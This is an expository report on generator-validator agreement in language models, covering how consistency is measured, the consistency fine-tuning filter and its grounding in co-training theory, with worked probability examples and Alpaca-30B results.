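# Generator-validator agreement as a filter for training data

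## How a model's answers and its own checks are compared

Generator-validator agreement, also called GV-consistency, measures whether a large language model's judgment of an answer is consistent with the answer the same model produced. The two can conflict even on very easy questions. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered 15 to "what is 7+8", then answered "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, used this case to introduce a way of counting such conflicts. They also proposed keeping the examples where the model's answer and its check agree, discarding the rest, and training the model on what remains. This proposal depends on the claim that the kept examples are more often correct.

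Researchers call a model the generator when they ask it to produce an answer, and the validator when they ask it to judge a proposed one. Usually the two share the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to compute its responses, and differ only in the prompt.

### Why one model gives conflicting responses

Given a text, a language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The question "what is 7+8" and the statement "7+8=15, True or False" are different texts, so they produce different probabilities, and ordinary training does not force the two sets to be consistent. Generating an answer and checking one are also different tasks. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that a validator typically chooses among a handful of tokens such as "True" and "False", while a generator builds its answer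 one token at a time from the whole vocabulary. They compare this to the difference between picking a name from a list and remembering it unaided.

To see how the difference arises, Davidson and colleagues invented facts that no model could have seen, for instance that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They then fine-tuned eight open models on paraphrases of these facts (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text). The models could confirm the facts before they could produce them. When the training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. Finally, the researchers rewrote the training sentences to replace the old answer with a new one, without marking the old one as wrong. The models then generated the new answer, but when checking answers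 they still accepted the old one as well as the new.

In arithmetic, the validator can be the weaker side. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes models that completed every sum correctly but still had trouble detecting simple errors in sums. The models compute the result mostly in the higher layers, but they check for matching numbers in the middle layers, before the result is fully available. Linking the two stages improved error detection considerably. The 7+8 case looks like the same problem, but ChatGPT's weights are closed, so outsiders cannot trace what happened inside it.

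Models are not consistently better at either giving answers or judging them, and the balance shifts as models improve. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, on 500 very hard exam questions. Along the series, accuracy rose faster at judging answers than at giving them. Each model judged other models' answers, which is easier to interpret than a model judging its own.

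### Defining agreement

Li and colleagues start with a simple count. They ask the model a question, then show it the question and its answer and ask whether the answer is correct. If the second response is yes, the example counts as consistent. The model's score is the percentage of consistent examples.

A validator that answers yes to everything scores 100%, whatever the generator wrote, so a model could reach a perfect score by losing all ability to judge. Li and colleagues propose two fixes, both of which add a random element hidden from the validator.

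One fix is to flip a coin before each question to decide whether the prompt asks the generator for a right answer or a wrong one. The variable *r* is 1 if the prompt asks for a right answer and −1 if it asks for a wrong one, and *v* is 1 if the validator answers "True" and −1 if it answers "False". The example counts as agreement when *v* = *r*.

Take the question "What is 89541 − 9374?". If the coin calls for a right answer and the generator writes 80167, then "True" is agreement and "False" is disagreement. If the coin calls for a wrong answer and the generator writes 98815, it is the other way round, and only "False" is agreement. To see what this does to the validator that always answers yes, let *a* be the share of answers it accepts among those requested as right, and *b* the share it accepts among those requested as wrong. With a fair coin,

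agreement = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*).

The simple count was *a* alone. A validator that accepts everything (*a* = *b* = 1) scores 50%, and so does one that guesses at random. To score higher, a validator must accept a larger share of the answers requested as right than of those requested as wrong.

That formula does not include the correct answer. If the generator is asked for a right answer and writes 80157, which is wrong, the result still counts as agreement when the validator accepts it. If the generator is asked for a wrong answer and accidentally writes the right one, 80167, a validator that correctly answers "True" produces a disagreement.

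The other repair shuffles the validator's options and leaves the generator's request unchanged. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the model has to make "The economy is bad" more humorous, and it answers with a joke that the economy is so bad that dollar bills might as well be kindling. The validator then sees both sentences, labeled A and B in random order, and has to choose the more humorous one. It agrees with the generator if it chooses the rewrite, so a validator that always answers A agrees about half the time. Shuffling removes the reward for always choosing the same letter, but other shortcuts can still work. A validator that always chose the longer sentence would probably do very well on this task without judging humor at all.

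### The six tasks and the 2023 results

Li and colleagues randomized the request in three tasks. Arithmetic consists of additions and subtractions with numbers of up to five digits. Plan arithmetic gives the model an equation, such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109, and asks it to change one number on the left to reach a new total. For a total of 52, the model can change the 4 to a 1. In the harmful-questions task, the model writes a harmless or harmful reply to a question such as how to accelerate global warming, and the validator judges whether the reply is harmful.

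The remaining tasks use shuffled options. Style transfer is the task with the joke about the economy. In question answering, the model writes one correct and one misleading answer to a trivia question, such as "Walter" and "John" for Bruce Willis's real first name, then picks the correct one. Prompt prioritization gives the model a persona and a task that conflicts with it, such as a gun control advocate writing about the benefits of the Second Amendment. The generator should stay consistent with the persona, and the validator picks which of two personas more likely wrote the text.

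Agreement in June 2023, in percent, with chance at about 50:

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | text-davinci-003 | Alpaca-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 75.6 | 84.4 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 66.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 | 50.2 |
| Prompt prioritization | 79.6 | 52.0 | 68.0 | 49.0 |
| Question answering | 89.6 | 95.3 | 86.9 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | 92.6 | 94.3 | 85.7 | 74.6 |
| Harmful questions | – | – | – | 51.6 |
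| Average | 79.1 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 59.9 |

The averages obscure large differences between tasks. Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, was within four points of chance on four of the six tasks, so its 59.9% average is above chance almost entirely because of trivia and style. GPT-4 was close to perfect on those two tasks but close to chance on prompt prioritization. The OpenAI models have no score for harmful questions because they returned the same stock reply to every input, so their averages cover five tasks, while Alpaca's covers six.

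### Measurements on newer models

Later models have done better on related tests. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked models for either an instance or a non-instance of a concept, such as a slant rhyme or the sunk cost fallacy. In a separate query, they asked the same model whether its text was an instance. The choice between the two requests was again random, so a model that always answered yes would do no better than chance. They report a score equal to twice the rate of disagreement, which corresponds to agreement of 68% for GPT-4o, about 70% for Claude 3.5, 98% for DeepSeek-R1 and slightly more for o3-mini, with 89% across all nine models. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That may help, but it cannot fully explain the higher rates, because Gemini 2.0 Flash,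 which is not a reasoning model, reached about 95%.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) ran twelve tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which produced 3,951 scored examples. Average agreement was 94% when the model had to write a valid example of a concept and then judge it, and 83% when it had to write an invalid one. Agreement fell to 46% when the model had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then say whether the reasoning was incomplete.

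The difference between the 94% and GPT-4's 76% is not a reliable measure of progress. In Mancoridis and Hitzig's yes/no tests, the matching verdict is always "yes". After requesting an invalid example, they ask whether the text is an invalid example, so a validator that answers yes to everything would again score 100%. They acknowledge that they have not separated this tendency from real consistency. For multiple-choice material, they also dropped questions that the model had initially answered wrongly, which probably removes some of the harder cases. Still, the models did not say yes to everything. Mistral Large agreed with itself on only 28% of its invalid examples. Conflict between generator and validator has become rare for some models on some tasks, but it has not disappeared.

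### Which answers the count leaves out

All of these counts cover only answers that the model wrote. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) consider that too narrow. They want the generator's and the validator's scores to correlate over the whole range of candidate answers, including ones the generator would seldom produce. The two can disagree, as they do in the small model Gemma-2-2B. Its most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", yet it answers no when asked whether olives are fruit. It also accepts that a poodle is a mammal, although "mammal" is a fairly unlikely continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

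The poodle case may not be a real conflict, though. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, a follow-up by a partly different team, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concede that a generator can give a valid answer a low probability because people rarely use the phrase. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" name the same condition, so a good validator should accept both, but a generator shouldn't be expected to produce them equally often. The team therefore corrects the generator's score for how common a phrase is before comparing it with the validator's. The binary definition of Li and colleagues avoids the problem by looking only at what the generator wrote, but this means that rare correct answers are seldom checked.

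### From a count to a filter

Li and colleagues turn the binary definition into a procedure for making training data, which they call consistency fine-tuning:

1. Collect questions or other inputs, without answers, and draw the random request or the random order for each.
2. Run the generator, and then run the validator on what the generator wrote.
3. Keep the pairs of responses that agree (the agreeing set) and discard the others (the disagreeing set).
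4. Fine-tune the model on both halves of each kept pair, so that the generator's response becomes more probable after the generator prompt and the validator's verdict more probable after the validator prompt.
5. Let the fine-tuned model produce a new batch of pairs, filter again and train again.

In symbols, step 4 maximizes the average of log *p*(*y*<sub>G</sub> | *x*<sub>G</sub>) + log *p*(*y*<sub>V</sub> | *x*<sub>V</sub>) over the agreeing set, where *x* is a prompt, *y* is the response to it, and the subscripts G and V mark the generator and validator roles. In step 5, each round trains the original model again, using data from the newer model. Li and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-30B. As agreement rises, more pairs pass the filter, so the training set grows from round to round. The main attraction of the method is that it needs no answer key, since correct labels are expensive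 and for many tasks do not exist.

The agreeing set also contains deliberately wrong answers. For example, if the prompt asks for a wrong answer to 89541 − 9374, the generator writes 98815, and the validator answers "False", the filter keeps the pair. This does no harm in principle, because the model learns 98815 as a response to a request for a wrong answer. A "correct" example in this setting is therefore one in which each response does what its prompt asked.

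Training a model on its own outputs can change it even without a filter, if only by giving it practice with the task's format. Li and colleagues therefore trained another copy of Alpaca-30B on all the pairs, both agreeing and disagreeing, as a control they called self-training. If consistency fine-tuning does better than self-training, the difference can be attributed to the filter. The comparison would not show why the filter helped, because filtering removes pairs in which the model contradicts itself and may also raise the share of correct answers. Agreement rose far more with the filter than without it, but this is expected when a model trains only on agreeing pairs, and it doesn't show whether the answers improved.

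Li and colleagues' paper gives some basis for three views of what agreement shows. Agreement may select correct examples, because an answer that the model both produces and accepts when checking is less likely to be wrong. It may mostly reflect the stronger role, so that when the validator is far better than the generator, or the reverse, the agreeing set is about as good as the better role alone would make it. Or it may reflect mistakes and habits that the two roles share, in which case the filter keeps the model's errors along with its knowledge.

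## The case that agreement selects correct examples

The view that agreement selects correct examples assumes that two imperfect judges who err for different reasons rarely make the same mistake. If one bookkeeper sometimes misreads a 7 as a 1 and another sometimes forgets to carry a digit, a total that both accept is more reliable than a total that only one of them has checked. Li and colleagues apply this reasoning to the generator and the validator. They argue that data on which the two agree are "more likely to be correct", which may be why training on those data could make a model more accurate as well as more consistent.

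Filtering raises the share of correct answers as long as the validator is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. If the generator and validator also make errors independently, their agreement is stronger evidence that an answer is correct, and researchers can estimate their error rates without an answer key.

### How acceptance changes the odds

Consider first the requests for a right answer. Let *g* be the generator's accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct. Let *t* be the true-acceptance rate, the share of those correct answers that the validator accepts, and *f* the false-acceptance rate, the share of the wrong answers that it accepts. An answer is correct and accepted with probability *gt*, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − *g*)*f*. Every accepted answer belongs to one of these two groups, so

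accuracy of accepted answers = *gt* / (*gt* + (1 − *g*)*f*).

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance that an answer is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong. Before the check, the odds are *g*/(1 − *g*). Among the accepted answers they are *gt* divided by (1 − *g*)*f*, which gives

odds after acceptance = *g*/(1 − *g*) × *t*/*f*.

Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by *t*/*f*, the likelihood ratio. Filtering raises accuracy if *t* is greater than *f* and lowers it if *t* is smaller. If the two rates are equal, the filter removes right and wrong answers in the same proportion, so accuracy doesn't change.

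Suppose a generator with *g* = 0.6 writes 1,000 answers, and a validator with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 checks them. It accepts 480 of the 600 correct answers and 120 of the 400 wrong ones:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 480 | 120 | 600 | 80% |
| Discarded | 120 | 280 | 400 | 30% |
| All answers | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 60% |

In odds, 1.5 before the check times 8/3 gives 4, or four correct answers for each wrong one.

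The kept answers are 50 percentage points more accurate than the discarded ones, but only 20 points more accurate than the original 1,000. The 20-point gap, which researchers call the generation-verification gap, measures how much filtering improved the training data's accuracy. It is also the gap to use when comparing filtering with self-training, which trains on all 1,000 answers. The 20-point gap equals the share of answers discarded times the gap between kept and discarded answers, here 0.4 × 50 = 20. A filter that discards only 5% of the answers can therefore raise accuracy by at most five points, however bad the discarded answers are.

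The validator's overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well it filters. The validator in the example is right about 76% of the answers. A much stricter one, with *t* = 0.4 and *f* = 0.05, is right about only 62%, because it rejects most of the correct answers. But its likelihood ratio is 8, and 92% of the 260 answers it keeps are correct. It also rejects 360 correct answers, which matters if they are the harder and more instructive ones.

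The benefit of filtering also depends on the generator's starting accuracy. If the generator is right 95% of the time, filtering with the original validator raises accuracy by only three points, because there are few errors to remove. If it is right 10% of the time, filtering more than doubles accuracy, to 23%, but most of the kept answers are still wrong.

When the request is for a wrong answer, the two roles agree if the validator rejects the answer. Rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by (1 − *f*)/(1 − *t*), which is 3.5 at the rates in the example. As before, the odds rise only if *t* exceeds *f*. The rates may differ from those for requested correct answers, since deliberate errors may be easier to spot than unintended ones. A validator could do well on requested errors and still miss the mistakes that the generator makes when asked for a correct answer.

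This argument doesn't assume that the validator's errors are independent of the generator's. The rates *t* and *f* are the validator's rates on this particular generator's answers, so *f* already reflects any tendency to accept that generator's mistakes.

### Two judges who err independently

Measuring *t* and *f* requires an answer key for the generator's own answers, which the agreement filter is meant to do without. The usual workaround is to assume that the judges are symmetric and conditionally independent. Symmetry means that each judge is equally good at recognizing right answers and wrong ones. Conditional independence means that, once the truth is fixed, an error by one judge doesn't make an error by the other more or less likely.

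Let *a* and *b* now stand for the accuracies of the two judges on a yes/no question. Both are right with probability *ab* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). With only two possible verdicts, they agree in exactly these cases, so

accuracy when they agree = *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

This is the acceptance formula with *g* = *a*, *t* = *b* and *f* = 1 − *b*. The odds that a shared verdict is right are *a*/(1 − *a*) times *b*/(1 − *b*), so the two judges' log-odds add and each judge's evidence counts in full.

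If two independent judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, they are both right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they agree on 58%. They are right 84.5% of the time when they agree (49/58), but each is right only half the time when they disagree. If a third, equally accurate independent judge also agrees, the shared answer is right about 93% of the time.

When both judges are worse than chance, the verdicts they agree on are usually wrong. Two judges with 40% accuracy agree on 52% of questions and are right on only 31% of those. A shared verdict is more likely right than wrong only if *a* + *b* is greater than 1, and it is more accurate than the first judge alone only if the second judge is better than chance. If the generator is 70% accurate and the validator is 40% accurate, the examples they agree on are 61% correct, which is worse than using no filter.

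Establishing that the judges are better than chance requires evidence other than their agreement rate. Two judges with 30% accuracy agree 58% of the time, exactly as often as two with 70% accuracy, but their shared verdicts are right only 15.5% of the time.

The argument can be much stronger for questions with many possible answers. If the validator works out the answer again from scratch and accepts the generator's answer only when the two match, it will accept a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Suppose the validator is right 70% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong numbers. Then *t* is 0.7 and *f* is 0.03, and if the generator is also 70% accurate, 98% of the answers they agree on are correct. An even spread is a generous assumption, because some slips, such as failing to carry a digit, are much more common than others. Still, a matching answer to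 a long calculation is better evidence than a validator's verdict of "True".

### Co-training

Machine learning researchers were using one classifier to supply labels for another by the late 1990s. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, considered problems where each example has two sets of features, which they called views. A web page, for instance, has the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. If a link contains the phrase "my advisor", the linked page is probably a professor's home page, and a classifier that reads only page text can train on the page with that label.

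The task in their experiment was to recognize course home pages among 1,051 pages from four university computer science departments. One classifier used only the text of the page, and the other used only the text of links pointing to it. Both classifiers started with the same 12 labeled pages, three of which were course pages. In each round, each classifier picked four pages from a small pool of unlabeled pages: the one it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. It added these to a shared training set under its own labels, and both classifiers then trained again on that set.

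After 30 rounds, the page-text classifier's error rate was 6.2%, compared with 12.9% when it trained on only the 12 labeled pages. The link-text classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4% to 11.6%, perhaps because links contain so few words. The error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1% to 5.0%. These are averages over five random splits of a single dataset, and Blum and Mitchell called for further experiments.

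Their theorem explains why such a procedure can work. The first classifier labels many pages, some of them wrongly, and the second classifier learns from these labels. Under conditional independence, nothing in the link text predicts which labels are wrong, so the errors act as random noise in the second classifier's training data. With enough pages the noise averages out, and the second classifier can become far more accurate than the labels it learned from. The proof applies to any classifier that can learn from randomly corrupted labels, and the first classifier only has to be slightly informative.

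The share of positive examples labeled negative and the share of negative examples labeled positive must add up to less than 1. In the notation above, these shares are 1 − *t* and *f*, so *t* must again be greater than *f*. With independence, even a small gap between *t* and *f* is enough for learning to high accuracy. If the errors followed a pattern in the second classifier's input, the classifier would learn the errors too.

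Blum and Mitchell found the independence assumption somewhat plausible because the person who writes a page is usually not the person who links to it. But they added that the theorem could be taken as a sign that independence is not so plausible, since such a strong conclusion follows from so little.

### Why disagreement limits error

Conditional independence also makes it possible to check accuracy without labels. Take two classifiers that choose between two labels, and look only at the examples with one particular true label. Let *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub> be their error rates on these examples, both below one half. The classifiers disagree when exactly one of them errs. Under conditional independence, the probabilities multiply, and the rate of disagreement is

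*d* = *e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>) + *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) = *e*<sub>1</sub> + *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − 2*e*<sub>1</sub>).

Because *e*<sub>1</sub> is below one half, the last term cannot be negative, so *d* ≥ *e*<sub>1</sub>. Swapping the two classifiers gives *d* ≥ *e*<sub>2</sub>. The same bounds hold for examples with the other label. Averaging over both labels shows that, across the whole set, neither classifier can be wrong more often than the two disagree.

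If the two error rates are equal, the equation gives their exact value. A disagreement rate of 42% means each classifier errs 30% of the time, as with the two judges above, and a rate of 10% means each errs about 5% of the time. This is the best theoretical argument for trusting agreement, since counting disagreements requires no labels.

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, proved a more general version that covers more than two labels, classifiers that sometimes abstain, and the uncertainty in estimating disagreement from a finite sample. They explain that if the two views are independent once the label is fixed, the label is the only thing that connects them. Two classifiers that largely agree, and don't simply give everything the same label, must therefore have picked up information about the label.

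However, unlabeled data cannot show which label is which. Two classifiers that systematically swapped "correct" and "wrong" would agree just as well, which is the same problem as with the two 30% judges. Dasgupta and colleagues resolve it with a few labeled examples. They also acknowledge that conditional independence is at best approximately true in practice.

Without independence, disagreement no longer gives an upper bound on error. Two copies of the same classifier never disagree, no matter how often they are wrong. Disagreement still gives a lower bound, because when two classifiers give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. *Co-Validation* uses disagreement this way to estimate error on unlabeled data.

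### Weaker conditions than independence

In *A New Analysis of Co-Training*, Wang and Zhou (2010) judge conditional independence to be too strong an assumption for real applications. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker conditions under which co-training still succeeds.

Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, replaced independence with weak dependence. Balcan, Blum and Yang, in *Co-Training and Expansion*, state the condition as follows. Let *S*<sub>1</sub> be any set of positive examples picked out by the first view and *S*<sub>2</sub> any set picked out by the second. Then, for some fixed α greater than zero,

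Pr(*S*<sub>2</sub> | *S*<sub>1</sub>) ≥ α Pr(*S*<sub>2</sub>).

Under independence, α would be 1. With a smaller α, the text of a course page may make some kinds of link less likely, but it cannot rule any of them out. Suppose α is ½ and the second classifier recognizes 99% of the course pages that the first one is confident about. It misses the other 1%, so the condition implies that it misses at most 2% of all course pages, even if the group the first classifier is confident about is tiny and unrepresentative.

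Balcan and colleagues weaken the requirement further, to a property they call expansion. At any stage, each classifier is confident about some of the positive examples. Expansion requires, for some fixed ε greater than zero and for every possible pair of such confident sets, that

Pr(exactly one is confident) ≥ ε × min[Pr(both are confident), Pr(neither is confident)].

There are always enough examples that only one classifier recognizes, so each can keep labeling new training examples for the other until they have covered nearly all the data.

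One of their examples shows how weak this condition is. The positive pages form many clusters by text and many by links, and each text cluster occurs with only three of the link clusters. Most combinations never occur, so neither independence nor weak dependence holds. But if the existing combinations connect the clusters well, a label can spread from a text cluster to its three link clusters, from there to other text clusters, and eventually through the whole collection.

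In exchange, the classifiers must never be "confident but wrong". When Balcan and colleagues relaxed this requirement in a rough analysis, they expected the share of correct labels to fall slowly at first and then rapidly once the confident sets covered most of the data. A validator that accepts 30% of wrong answers is far from meeting the strict requirement. Expansion is also a condition for labels to spread through the data, and it doesn't guarantee that any particular agreed label is right.

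### Can one network act as two judges?

Li and colleagues compare their method to co-training, with the generator prompt and the validator prompt as the two views. They note that the two classifiers in co-training perform the same task, whereas in their method the generator writes answers and the validator checks them.

The shared input is a bigger problem for the analogy. In co-training, each classifier uses features that the other does not receive. But the validator reads the same question as the generator, along with the generator's answer, and it usually runs on the same weights. Blum and Mitchell give identical views as their example of a case where unlabeled data may not help. When the generator and validator are the same network, a false belief stored in the weights can affect both judgments, so they can agree for reasons other than the truth.

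Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether the generator's and validator's errors are independent. On trivia questions, Alpaca-30B's two roles disagreed 20% of the time before any consistency fine-tuning. If they were independent and better than chance, neither could be wrong more than 20% of the time. But the generator scored 66% and the validator 65%, so each was wrong on about a third of the questions. With those scores, independent roles would agree about 55% of the time, but these agreed 80% of the time. The comparison is imprecise because the generator's score requires an exact match, which fails some correct answers, and because both of the answers offered can be wrong. Still, the difference is large enough to make independence unlikely. In arithmetic, where the model could reason step by step, the roles disagreed 37% of the time and had error rates of 33% and 26%. Neither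 error rate exceeds the disagreement rate, so the result is compatible with independence but doesn't establish it.

A co-training classifier learns most from examples that only the other classifier recognizes, whereas the agreement filter discards examples on which the generator and validator conflict and trains on those where they already agree. In *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, Wang and Zhou (2017) guarantee improvement only if the two classifiers' initial disagreement rate exceeds the larger error rate plus half the smaller one, which is 15% for two classifiers that each err 10% of the time. If the classifiers never disagree, co-training becomes self-training. Co-training theory therefore supports agreement more as a sign of correctness than as a source of new knowledge.

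Defenders of the filter have a good reply to the objection about shared input. According to Wang and Zhou, it matters that the classifiers have different biases, not whether their disagreement comes from two sets of features. Researchers have made versions of co-training work with a single set by using two learning algorithms or two parameter settings. On this reasoning, two prompts could serve as two judges if they draw on different enough abilities.

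Some evidence suggests that generation and validation can fail for different reasons within the same model. Davidson and colleagues found that models gain and lose the two abilities at different rates, and *The Validation Gap* traced computing sums and checking them to different layers. Neither finding measures how often both abilities fail on the same question.

In plan arithmetic, the generator has to choose which number to change in 4×19 + 3×11, and what to change it to, so that the expression equals 52. The validator only has to calculate the proposed answer, such as 1×19 + 3×11. A poor choice by the generator doesn't make that calculation harder, so their errors could be close to independent. In trivia, by contrast, both roles rely on the same stored facts. A model that has learned the wrong first name for Bruce Willis will tend to give that name as the generator and accept it as the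 validator.

Li and colleagues likewise expect filtering by agreement to help most on tasks where the generator and validator have complementary strengths, citing arithmetic, prompt prioritization and harmful questions. They argue that on these tasks, the examples where both roles agree are better than either role could provide alone. As evidence, they report that both roles improved on these tasks after training, but this is indirect because training can help for reasons other than cleaner data. When one role is much stronger, they expect agreement mostly to reflect that role.

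The basic argument holds even without independence. Correlated errors raise *f*, which lowers the likelihood ratio, but the accepted answers are still more accurate than the unfiltered ones as long as *t* stays above *f*. Testing whether it does requires an answer key for a sample of the generator's own answers, including mistakes it actually made. A few hundred marked answers are enough to distinguish a *t* of 0.8 from an *f* of 0.3, but not from an *f* of 0.78. When the two rates are that close, the filter would hardly improve the data anyway.

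## The case that agreement mostly reports the stronger role

Li and colleagues argue that when a generator and a validator differ greatly in ability, the set of examples they agree on "primarily reflects the performance of the stronger side". Similarly, if a chess grandmaster and a beginner both approve a move, it is probably a good move, but almost all of the evidence comes from the grandmaster. Li and colleagues therefore expect that training on the agreed examples can improve only the weaker role.

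On this view, the kept examples may be more accurate than the rest, but the accuracy comes mainly from one role. If nearly all of it comes from the validator, almost any generator would work. If nearly all of it comes from the generator, the check mostly wastes computing time and throws away good answers.

### Limiting cases

Suppose a validator accepts 99% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are correct. If it is right only 10% of the time, 92% still are. If the validator accepted no wrong answers, every accepted answer would be correct, however rarely the generator was right.

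However, "near-perfect" is a demanding standard when correct answers are rare. If the generator is right 1% of the time, only 50% of the answers the same validator accepts are correct. Nie and colleagues report that, on a set of very hard questions, their validation system passed 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, while human reviewers passed 4%. So at least two thirds of the answers the system passed were wrong. If it passed all the correct answers, it rejected about 92% of the wrong ones, but wrong answers outnumbered correct ones by 24 to 1.

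At the other extreme, an uninformative validator (*t* = *f*) leaves accuracy at *g*, the generator's own level. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and found that its own probabilities were a nearly uninformative check on its answers. The model's single best guess was right 20.2% of the time. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the candidate to which it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time.

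Weak checks also occur in practice. Many developers of code models keep only the programs that pass tests written by another model. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) argues that how well such tests detect errors limits the quality of the data, and cites an earlier comparison in which filtering with them did not improve on unfiltered data. Human annotators found substantial gaps in the tests.

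With a near-perfect generator, most of the validator's rejections are mistakes. Suppose 990 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the validator accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. It rejects 205 answers, of which 198 are correct. Filtering raises accuracy from 99% to 99.6% but discards about a fifth of the data.

Feng and colleagues also prove a theorem about how far one role can make up for the other. They consider a classifier that chooses between two labels and trains on unlimited examples labeled by another model, after a validator has filtered them. In this report's notation, training succeeds if the generator's error rate is below

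1 / (1 + *f*/*t*),

which is the same as requiring the generator's odds times *t*/*f* to exceed 1. In other words, correct labels must outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. Without a filter, the generator can be wrong up to 50% of the time. With *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3 the limit rises to 73%, and with a perfect validator it rises to 100%. Below the limit the classifier becomes perfectly accurate, and above it the classifier learns the two labels the wrong way round. Such a sharp switch requires unlimited data and idealized conditions, but the trade-off between the roles is the same one that appears in the limiting cases.

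### Unequal judges

A much weaker judge adds a little to a stronger one. Suppose two independent judges answer yes-or-no questions correctly 95% and 60% of the time. They are both right on 57% of questions and both wrong on 2%, so when they agree they are right 96.6% of the time (57/59), only 1.6 points more often than the stronger judge alone. Two independent judges with 70% accuracy agree about as often as this pair, but they are 14.5 points more accurate when they agree than either is alone.

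Agreement with the 60% judge multiplies any partner's odds of being right by 1.5. Here it raises the stronger judge's odds from 19 to 28.5, which cuts an already low error rate by about a third. The stronger-role view is therefore more convincing as a claim about percentage points of accuracy than as a claim about how much evidence agreement adds.

However, the filter discards the 41% of questions on which the two judges disagree, and the stronger judge is right on 93% of those. Someone who knew which judge was stronger could train on all of that judge's answers at 95% accuracy, instead of on 59% of them at 96.6%.

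The prediction about training rests on the same numbers. Labels in the agreeing set are 37 points more accurate than the weaker judge's own labels, but barely more accurate than the stronger judge's.

### Alpaca-30B before and after training

Li and colleagues base their claim on Alpaca-30B's accuracy as a generator and as a validator, before and after consistency fine-tuning. The table below shows these accuracies in percent and compares the first round of training on agreeing pairs with self-training on all pairs.

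| Task | Generator: before | Self-training | Agreeing pairs | Validator: before | Self-training | Agreeing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 66.8 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 74.3 | 74.5 | 86.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | 44.1 | 43.4 | 63.1 | 97.0 | 97.1 | 96.5 |
| Prompt prioritization | 41.8 | 40.4 | 77.7 | 81.7 | 82.1 | 91.6 |
| Question answering | 66.3 | 68.4 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 66.5 | 69.1 |
| Style transfer | 89.2 | 88.4 | 92.2 | 75.4 | 75.2 | 82.7 |
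| Harmful questions | 75.4 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 85.7 | 91.4 | 96.2 |

Question answering and style transfer offer modest support for the claim that agreement mostly reflects the stronger role. In both tasks, the validator improved but the generator did not end up ahead of self-training. In question answering, the generator finished 1.3 points below self-training, but the validator finished only 2.6 points above it. In style transfer, the generator beat self-training by 3.8 points after the first round and fell back to the same level only by the third.

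Plan arithmetic fits this explanation much better, although Li and colleagues do not discuss the task in this context. The validator started at 97.0% and hardly changed. The generator started at 44.1% and gained 19 points, while self-training did not improve it. One would expect this if a strong validator picked out the generator's good answers and the generator learned from them.

Both roles improved in the three tasks that Li and colleagues call complementary, but in prompt prioritization, one of the three, the validator started 40 points ahead. Question answering is their example of one role being much stronger, yet the roles started less than a point apart. Li and colleagues offer the explanation based on relative strength after seeing which roles improved, and they give no separate measure of strength that could have predicted which roles would improve.

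The validator's gain in prompt prioritization is especially puzzling. If the two roles had erred independently at their starting rates, the validator's verdicts would have been correct 76% of the time when the generator agreed and 86% when it disagreed, because the generator wrote in character less than half the time. The filter would then have given the validator worse labels than self-training did, yet the validator finished 9.5 points ahead of self-training. Either the validator's error rates on Alpaca's own texts were quite different from those on the test, or it learned from something other than cleaner labels.

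The test scores could well be misleading, because Li and colleagues did not test the validator on Alpaca's own answers. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the wrong sums, the misleading trivia answers, and the texts for harmful questions and prompt prioritization. For style transfer, the validator judged positive and negative versions of Yelp reviews, whereas the training data covered 40 styles, from satirical to academic.

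### Why raw accuracies cannot rank the roles

A validator that chooses between two options gets 50% by guessing, but a generator that guesses at 89541 − 9374 will almost never be right. Alpaca-30B's trivia scores of 66.3% as a generator and 65.4% as a validator are therefore very different achievements. The generator had to find each answer among a very large number of possible ones, while the validator scored only about 15 points above chance.

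Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a validator could get by always giving the more common verdict. They subtract 50 points if half of the proposed answers are wrong, and 90 if only 10% are wrong, because a validator that accepts every answer would then be right 90% of the time.

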